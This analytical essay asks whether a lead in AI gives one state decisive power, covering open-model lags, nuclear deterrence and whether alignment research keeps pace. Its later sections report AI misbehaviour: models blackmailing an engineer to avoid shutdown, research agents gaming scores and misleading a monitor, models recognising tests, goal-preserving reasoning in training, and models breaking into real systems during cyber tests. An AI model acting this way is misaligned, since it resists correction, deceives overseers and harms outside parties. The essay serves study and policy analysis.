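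On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* from benchmark scores compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used the same firm's index and found that the gap had narrowed from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

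The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two groups used different tests, so Epoch's higher estimate doesn't show that the gap had widened again.

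All these figures depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. yaroslavvb matches DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, with an American model 9.8 months older. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* matches it with GPT-4o, which was about seven months old at the time. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The private figure is probably closer to the gap in real ability.

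Epoch AI is the most useful source for testing whether the lag in months or the gap in capability stays constant, because it reports both on one scale. It found that open-weight models were on average three months and 7 points behind on its capabilities index in October 2025, and four months and 8 points behind for the period from January to May 2026. If the frontier had doubled its speed between the two measurements, as METR found at Anthropic, a constant three-month lag would have widened the gap to about 14 points, while a constant 7-point gap would have shortened the lag to about six weeks. Instead, both rose slightly. METR's finding covers one company, including models it had not released, and the speedup may not have reached the public models that Epoch compares. The changes in Epoch's figures are also small enough that rounding could explain much of them.

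Another problem is that these lags are measured backward. As Dborin explains in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, researchers take the best open model and ask how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. A calendar lead is measured forward, as the time until the follower reaches the leader's present ability. The two are equal when the follower repeats the leader's path at the same speed, but they differ when only the leader accelerates. In the last row of the table above, the follower needs another 19 months to reach the leader's present ability, yet the leader was at the follower's level only about five months ago. A published lag of five months could therefore correspond to a much longer calendar lead.

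Forecasting from past lags is also risky. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, predicted that open models would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka estimated that they were three months behind.

#### Unreleased models

The largest source of error is probably that companies don't release their best systems right away, and may never release some of them. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one three months later, after holding it for one month. The public gap is three months, but the Chinese company finished its model six months after the American one. The public gap would be right if both companies held their models for four months, and too large if the Chinese company held its model longer than the American one did.

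Unreleased models matter more when AI does AI research, because a company can use a model to build the next one without selling it. The gap between released models could then stay at three months while the gap between unreleased ones grew. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in takeoff for this reason. If they do, public benchmarks will become a less reliable measure of the lead when governments most need to know it.

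### What narrows a lead

*Theft* can remove an AI lead overnight. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but, as Kokotajlo points out, still needed four more years to build a bomb. It had to produce the plutonium and build the factories itself, whereas a country that steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. If the model can do AI research, the thief also gains the leader's speed, at least until the leader's next generation of models. This is why *Situational Awareness* argues that China's chances depend on how well American laboratories guard their secrets. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that spying probably increases enmity as well as shrinking the lead, and both make accidents more likely. But more secrecy can make AI systems harder for outsiders to examine.

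*Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is cheaper than theft and requires only access to the stronger model. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei described it as a continuing security problem. Companies can look for signs of distillation, because a distilled model often picks up the mannerisms of the original, and some hide their models' step-by-step reasoning to make copying harder. Because a follower can distill only a model it can use, distillation helps it catch up with what the leader has released, but helps much less with what the leader is keeping back.

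*Published methods* work like the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy. Bostrom argued in 2017 that if all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers then work close to the frontier, which makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Open-weight models limit how far behind anyone can fall. A country with no AI laboratory can download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and, if it has the chips to run it, be about three months behind the public frontier. This increases the number of countries and companies that are only months behind the American leaders, though it does not bring Moonshot any closer to them.

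### What widens a lead

RAND has modeled two competing economies to work out when a temporary lead in AI becomes a lasting one. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it, their hardware and, in some versions, their capital. A gap in one of these can widen the others. A country with better AI can earn more from it, buy more chips with the money, and use them to build better AI. A follower could copy the leader's latest method and still fall behind because it could not afford enough computing power to use it on the same scale.

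Export controls are an attempt to widen this gap. Amodei, who hopes to use the time they gain to work on safety, told ChinaTalk that he expected small-scale smuggling to get around them. He cited an unconfirmed estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, including some 10,000 of a type it could not legally buy. But a million chips would cost close to $100 billion, and he thought a purchase of that size would be much harder to hide. He conceded that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, which he considered too late to matter. Amodei's company competes with the firms these controls restrict, so he has a commercial as well as a strategic interest in the controls.

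Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in data centers abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. A company's newest major model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Moonshot's average lag would therefore grow by about three months even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as before. The lag for China as a whole would grow less if other Chinese companies released strong models in between.

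Companies can also protect a lead by withholding models, which prevents distillation but gives up the income from selling them. Withholding a dangerous model may achieve little if others soon match it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that this has already happened in cybersecurity, where companies can no longer restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Selling models, however, can help a company learn from its customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training models directly on users' feedback, which developers of downloadable models mostly do not see.

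### Which trend would support which reading

Suppose the doubling time at the frontier falls from 3.6 months to 1.8 over the next year. If the follower's lag stays at three months, the leader's systems will go from 1.8 times to 3.2 times as able as the follower's. That would support the first-mover reading's premise that leads grow, and a lengthening lag would support it more strongly. If the leader's systems instead stay 1.8 times as able, the lag will fall to six weeks. That would undercut the premise, because the leader's advantage in ability would not have grown despite faster progress.

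New models come out in bursts, so one release can lengthen or shorten the lag by months. A trend would need to hold over several releases from each side on private tests, preferably with unreleased models included. The public figures for 2026 show a lag of a few months and no clear trend.

A growing capability lead would still not provide the safety margin Aschenbrenner wants, because he measures that margin in months. The public gap is about three months, much closer to the two-month lead he feared than to the two-year lead he hoped for. If American companies have no large hidden lead, the United States would have to more than double that gap to spend six months on safety and still finish first.

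## Testing whether a lead in AI gives decisive power over other states

Iraq had no nuclear weapons when the coalition routed it in 1991, but China has about 600 warheads and Russia has thousands. Either could lose most of its army and still destroy its enemy's cities, so a lead in AI is decisive against them only if it can disable their nuclear deterrent or make it irrelevant.

Deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The political scientist James Fearon explains its effects in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution," a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of the US population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.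 Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the outcome. He says a confrontation between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

To escape this, a leader in AI would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch, block the order to use them, stop the missiles in flight, or outgrow its rival so completely that the weapons no longer mattered.

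### Finding every submarine and launcher

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find because the ocean is vast and noisy, seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discuss how AI might help find submarines and mobile missiles. It could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to detect submarines. It could also search the images that intelligence agencies already collect for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles between hiding places.

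The side hiding its weapons has cheap countermeasures. It can build decoys, jam sensors or hang netting over roads, and none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. The attacker also has to find everything at once, since a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99% chance against each. In practice, failures would tend to be correlated, because one software flaw could make the attacker miss a whole class of launchers, and the attacker can't rehearse against the real targets to find such flaws.

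Strategists disagree about whether near-complete success would be worth much. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless. US policy has long treated limiting the damage as worthwhile, because losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20.

New sensors take years to build. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects radar and laser satellites, backed by underwater drones, to expose submarines. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of one such radar constellation in 2028. Better analysis of existing data could come much sooner than new sensors, and a rival might not notice it.

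Slow production can hurt the defender too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first US Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. A breakthrough in submarine detection could easily arrive within those 11 years. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and the US Navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

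### Blocking the order to retaliate

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way AI might help disable a rival's command systems, and the hardest to assess. An intruder might blind early-warning systems or delay a launch order. Deploying software takes less time than deploying satellites, but getting into a closed military network and staying there unnoticed could still take a long time.

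Defenders can keep these networks physically separate from the internet, communicate over several independent channels, and use AI to search for their own weaknesses. The US command system has more than 150 components, and some countries have command bunkers 700 meters underground. States also plan for losing their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country.

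Fearon points out that communications disabled by a cyberattack would eventually recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The cyberattack would mainly give the attacker time to do that.

### Stopping the missiles

A missile shield must be almost perfect to stop a large arsenal, but it can be weaker if an earlier strike has destroyed most of the missiles. Suppose a rival has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and the shield has a 90% chance of stopping each missile. If the rival launches all 100, about ten get through. If it has only five left, there is a 59% chance that the shield stops them all, which still leaves the attacker with a 41% risk of at least one nuclear explosion on its own territory. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post that expects deterrents mainly to buy time, finds an incomplete strike backed by a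 shield more plausible than a perfect strike.

AI could help a missile shield predict missile paths and tell warheads from decoys, and it could make interceptors cheaper. A rival can respond with more missiles, more decoys, or missiles that maneuver. It can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia, for example, is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, which no missile shield would stop.

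AI can improve the design of a missile interceptor, but Congress still has to fund its production. The United States is trying to build a national missile shield called Golden Dome, whose space-based layer does not yet exist and could require thousands of interceptors (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) gives cost estimates of $185 billion from the Pentagon and $1.2 trillion from the Congressional Budget Office. The Trump administration estimates that construction will take three years, which the forum post describes as generous. In November 2026, Senate appropriators sharply cut a $17 billion request for the program in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

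Pimpale thinks AI will change these economics. A shield is uneconomical if an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million. But much of the cost of aerospace equipment is engineering and paperwork, which AI could automate. Pimpale forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, so the country with better AI could afford both a huge shield and a huge sensor network.

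Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cost cut look difficult. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two launch companies he examines. If AI made both free, total costs would fall to between 31% and 51% of their current level. Reaching a tenth would also require cutting about 70 to 80% of the remaining costs, which include materials, parts and factory work. Cheaper engineering at suppliers would help, but the cut would still be large. His example of a profitable shield also assumes a hundredfold reduction in the cost of interceptors, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only make an interceptor as expensive as the missile, before counting decoys.

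The rival's costs would also have to stay high. If its AI is only months behind, it may soon be able to build missiles and decoys more cheaply too.

### Can anyone put limits on a superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome all these obstacles. Amadori and colleagues quote his claim that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Tan assumes the same in his model, where a state that comes second in the race to AGI cannot credibly threaten a second strike.

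Fearon thinks this is unlikely, even for AI that vastly exceeds human ability. Some limits do not depend on intelligence. No machine can know in advance which route a general will choose by a private coin toss, or calculate reliable odds for an untried attack with thousands of uncertain steps. Even a brilliant weapon design has to get through factories, budgets and training, where people with conflicting interests make thousands of small decisions. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be intractable for any computer. Winter-Levy is unsure about this stronger claim.

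The usual reply is that nobody can set bounds on what a superintelligence could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. It also argues, against Fearon, that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable, and gives the example of viruses before modern medicine.

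A gorilla listing the weapons humans might have would not have included the rifle, and we may be similarly unable to foresee what a superintelligence could do. That is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence will survive. But our ignorance is not evidence that a superintelligence could overcome deterrence, or do so before a rival responds. Fearon calls arguments that rely on such ignorance "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. He argues that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

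The reply also gives reason to doubt that a developer could control a superintelligence. A developer that plans to isolate the system, watch it and shut it down if necessary assumes that the system's abilities have limits. If the system could defeat every precaution of a nuclear state that had spent decades preparing for attack, it could probably defeat the developer's precautions too.

A supporter of racing can answer that the developer has an easier task than the rival, because the developer trains the system and may be able to make it want to obey. If it does, its abilities need no limit. This is possible, but the argument then depends entirely on alignment, because the developer could not reliably contain the system if alignment failed. Someone who trusts an isolated network to contain an AI should also expect a similar network to have a fair chance of keeping an AI out of a rival's command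 system.

Fearon's argument is weaker on timing, because he expects states to restore their deterrents when AI threatens them, and that takes time. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast rivals adapt. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in weeks, a leader might locate its rival's launchers before the rival changed how it hid them. The leader would still need time to build satellites or interceptors, so the danger is greatest where new software alone is enough to threaten a deterrent. The rival could also deploy netting and decoys quickly, but only if it knew it needed them.

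The leader's government would then have to trust the result. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and risk the country on that claim. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that people often overrate a technology early in its life, so an overconfident government might act on a decisive advantage it did not have.

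This evidence favors Fearon's argument when the leader is a few months ahead of China, but his argument is much weaker if one country makes a sudden leap that its rivals cannot see.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might try to avoid the nuclear problem by becoming vastly richer than its rivals. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how this could happen. When countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, more output can buy more workers, who produce still more output, and growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with

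output after *t* years = Y ÷ (1 − kYt),

where Y is the country's starting output and k sets the pace. Suppose the leader starts with twice the follower's output and k is 0.025.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 15 | 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 19 | 40 | 1.9 | 21 |

The formula reaches infinity in year 20, so it can describe only the period before growth runs into physical limits. It also treats each country as a closed economy. If the other countries trade with one another, they grow as one bloc, and the leader can outgrow them only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise that share above half, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

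The strongest objection is that technology spreads. An American AI company would earn most by selling its services where the factories are. Its AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots, but the robots and the factory would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop this spread, giving up some of its own income. A reader of the essay's LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that copying and spying happen at human speed, so a country with a long enough head start could stay ahead of both.

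*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, ran thousands of 20-year simulations of two competing economies. The follower tended to catch up in about 20% of them. In 39 to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which took about ten years on average. These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the strength of technological feedback evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values make a lead self-reinforcing. Those values produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps.

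In another RAND model, covering 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could raise growth by 3.8 percentage points, which would make an economy about twice as large after 20 years as it would otherwise have been. The two models' results differ so much because they make different assumptions about what AI can do, and neither model shows which assumptions are right.

Even a hundredfold gap might not make other states obey. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still cannot make it yield on the issues it cares about most. Sytsma also says that economic dominance does not imply the power to coerce. He assumes in his model that the leader keeps control of its AI.

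Wealth could still work indirectly, by paying for sensors and missile defenses or by wearing a rival down. The forum post suggests that Russia, with little AI of its own, might eventually collapse politically with its warheads intact, as the Soviet Union did. China would be much harder to outlast, according to the post, because it can use its own AI to grow its economy and strengthen its deterrent.

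### What does it mean to lead in AI?

In his September 2026 essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei warns that a lead in AI would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he objects that Amodei does not explain how a better model would lead to military domination. A country that wants AI-driven drones also needs minerals, components, energy, factories, engineers and trained military units. If China used AI in more factories while the United States had the best model, it would be unclear which country was leading.

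Bauschard asks what a lead in AI lets one side do to the other. An advantage matters if it works reliably outside a benchmark, defeats the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed at scale, and lasts beyond the next model release. The public gap of about three months doesn't establish any of these. Bauschard also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

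Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the rival. Fearon accepts that early users of AI may gain a great deal against countries without nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. A lead could therefore be decisive over many countries but not over China. Aschenbrenner's argument for racing depends on a lead being decisive over China.

The following signs would help a reader judge whether a lead is turning into that kind of power.

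| What to watch | Signs that a lead is becoming decisive | Signs that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| From design to deployment | New weapons designed with AI enter service in large numbers within months | Models improve, but budgets, testing and production take as long as before |
| Cost of attack and defense | Interceptors and sensors become cheaper than the missiles and decoys they must defeat | The rival can still restore its deterrent for less than the leader spends |
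| The rival's adaptation | The leader fields new systems faster than the rival can disperse or replace its weapons | The rival matches new abilities or finds cheap countermeasures |
| Economic growth | The leader's bloc passes half of world output, grows much faster than others for years, and keeps its technology at home | Its companies sell AI abroad and factories elsewhere gain as much |
| Bargaining | A nuclear-armed rival gives way on matters it had treated as vital | The rival still refuses, despite a growing gap in AI |

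The economic signs are useful only if governments act on them early. In Sytsma's simulations with self-reinforcing technology, a follower that waited until the leader was five times richer prevented a hundredfold gap only about 12% of the time, even with strong measures. As for the military signs, outsiders can see satellites and missile defenses under construction, but they may not notice an intelligence agency getting much better at analyzing data it already has.

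## Testing whether alignment keeps pace with capability

The first-mover argument also assumes that the leader keeps control of its system. In a fast takeoff, that depends largely on whether alignment research speeds up too. Several experiments and some alarming incidents in 2026 are relevant to this.

### Why speed might leave alignment behind

Developers who expect to have little time with each generation of AI could start safety research earlier, but this would only partly help, because some faults do not appear until models reach a new level of ability.

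Anthropic found such a fault in its Claude 4 models in 2025. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to Anthropic's safety training at the time, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not teach models how to behave once they could use tools and act on their own.

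In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models get smarter, they work in settings less and less like those they were trained in, and the values they learned may not carry over. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Because OpenAI profits from speed, this admission is more credible from him than it would be from a campaigner.

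Developers can also try to catch bad behavior that training fails to prevent. *Returning to ARC*, an essay that compares approaches to alignment, observes that even optimists expect these methods to break down eventually, when people can no longer recognize malicious behavior even if it is pointed out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the essay argues that the methods may all fail together. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. All three would miss it one time in a thousand if they failed independently, but one time in ten if they always failed together.

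### If AI does the safety research too

Suppose two projects each need 12 months of human work. One makes a model more capable and the other makes it safe. AI can do part of each project, and does that part ten times faster than people. If 5% of the capability work still needs people, that project takes 0.6 + 1.14 months, or about 1.7 months. If 25% of the safety work still needs people, that project takes 3 + 0.9 months, or 3.9 months. The next table varies the speed of the AI.

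| Speed of AI on the work it can do | Capability project | Safety project | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| 2 times faster | 6.3 months | 7.5 months | 1.2 months |
| 10 times faster | 1.7 months | 3.9 months | 2.2 months |
| 100 times faster | 0.7 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |

However fast the AI gets, the gap never exceeds 2.4 months, the difference between the human parts of the two projects. A leader with a three-month calendar lead could therefore wait for the safety project to finish and still be ahead. But if every generation of AI needs its own safety project, a second wait would use up the lead. A developer that doesn't wait will have finished two capability projects and begun a third by the time it finishes the first safety project.

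The 5% and 25% are invented. If the shares were reversed, safety would finish first, so the result depends on which kind of work is easier to automate. The developer can also change the result by moving people to the safety project. If the human part of that project can be split among several teams, five times as many people could cut it from 3 months to 0.6. More staff would not help if the time is spent waiting to see how a model behaves over weeks of use.

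Research is easiest to automate with AI when a computer can check the results, since an agent can then try many ideas without asking anyone. Much capability work can be checked this way, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster. Some alignment work can be too, but an honest model and one that only acts honest may give the same answers on a test.

Pachocki nevertheless puts much of his hope in automated alignment researchers. In a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI has put less effort into improving its models at mathematics research because it considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. Mowshowitz objects that these two goals require very similar abilities. A company that builds a good automated alignment researcher will probably also have built a good capability researcher, and will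 then have to decide how much computing power to give each.

The automated researchers do not have to be perfectly aligned. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. People would need enough control over such systems to get useful safety work from them, and could then use that work to make the next generation safer. The plan requires each generation to be trustworthy enough to help make its successor safer, which is less demanding than aligning a superintelligence directly.

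### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude agents on a small version of the problem of supervising a smarter AI. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and researchers look for training methods that bring out the stronger model's full ability despite the teacher's mistakes. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it could. Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached 0.23. The agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

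The success was narrower than the score suggests. The student and teacher were both small models, and the technology news site The Decoder reported that the gains vanished on a production model. Anthropic's researchers also say in their technical report that they had not anticipated the ways the agents gamed the score. They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and trying them out to designing good tests.

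A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small open-weight models. The problems included deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the score with the other agents. They were not allowed to copy the behavior of a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

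The best method improved the model's behavior on all ten problems, including on a test the agents had not known about. It also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the problems in long conversations with an AI auditor that invents new scenarios. When the agents worked toward only one test, the improvement did not generalize, which supports the view that the main shortage is of good tests.

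Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in technical safety research, covering seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents found something better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

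The safer models may have become worse at following instructions. Their scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their check used so few questions that it could miss a drop of about 11 points.

In the experiment most relevant to takeoff, a weaker model tried to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one raised the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, and used only about 2,400 training examples. If this works for every generation, alignment could keep up with a fast takeoff. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same kind of audit that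 produced the score, and its speed advantage came from having a score to optimize. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In the worked example's terms, the August experiment greatly reduced the human share of one kind of safety work. People still had to build the tests and decide which behaviors to measure. Models failed METR's evaluation-design task, so this part may remain hard to automate for some time.

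Harder problems may also take longer to test. An agent could in principle run 96 half-hour experiments in 48 hours, but only one if the fault shows up only after a model has worked on its own for two days. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. More computing power would allow more experiments at once, but an agent would still have to wait whenever it needs the result of one experiment to design the next.

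The AI doing the research may also be untrustworthy. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had rerun the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed their proposals. The study reported no methods produced by cheating. However, these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and an AI that wanted alignment research to fail could deliberately do it badly. In June, Anthropic published a framework for testing defenses against this. The danger is greatest when the work can't be scored and a person has to judge whether it is any good.

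### Does good behavior carry over to new situations?

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways to reduce the misbehavior they had found in Claude 4. The obvious method, training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well, reduced misbehavior on their tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

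Kutasov and colleagues got the same result with one twenty-eighth as much data of a very different kind, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The AI in these conversations doesn't use tools or face a dilemma of its own, yet training on its advice changed how the model behaved when it did both. The model also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on imitations of the test. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, since misbehavior went back up to 19% when they left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

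In another experiment, training on documents about those values and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents also affect later training. Two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand.

These results are encouraging because they show that developers can sometimes teach a principle instead of a list of cases. They also show how easily a developer could fool itself. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 also scored 0% on Anthropic's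 misalignment evaluations because it recognized them as tests.

Results on newer models are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey and Kutasov work at the same company, and their accounts are compatible because some training carries over and some doesn't. Developers find out which does by training many versions and testing each one, and a race leaves less time for this.

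Lindsey also reports that it is getting harder to notice when training has failed. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before answering. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Pachocki concedes that such monitoring is becoming less reliable at OpenAI, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. It is unclear whether these methods will be ready before written reasoning stops being informative.

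In October 2026, the safety organization Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, occasionally reasons without prompting about how its behavior in training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could protect goals they do not want. A model that behaves well in training to avoid being changed would look aligned on every test it believed was part of training.

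### When models attacked real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but an outside partner's mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judges the behavior misaligned because the models discounted signs that their targets were real and recklessly continued the task. It finds no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

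The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in the test that ended with malicious code on a public software site. In October, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up in which it replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Since it could already recognize the harm, better knowledge of right and wrong would not have been enough to stop it.

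Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as two alignment problems behind the incidents. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released versions, and poor security made the incidents possible. But a government that relies on an AI to defeat a rival's military would also be giving it a narrow task and extensive access.

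Newer Claude models attacked less in the institute's replays, but they were also more likely to say that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may come from better values and some from better recognition of tests, and the replays do not separate the two.

Anthropic's search for incidents also shows how long a failure can go unnoticed. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million similar sessions would produce about 21. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. At METR's latest doubling time, AI time horizons nearly quadruple in that time. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

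### What today's failures can tell us about superintelligence

The incidents show that leading developers cannot yet make their models reliably stay within limits, but this does not mean that a superintelligence would try to take power. In Anthropic's four cases, the models were recklessly carrying out tasks they had been given, whereas most AI takeover scenarios involve a system with lasting goals that its developers did not intend. Some of today's failures may also come from poor judgment, which could improve as models get smarter.

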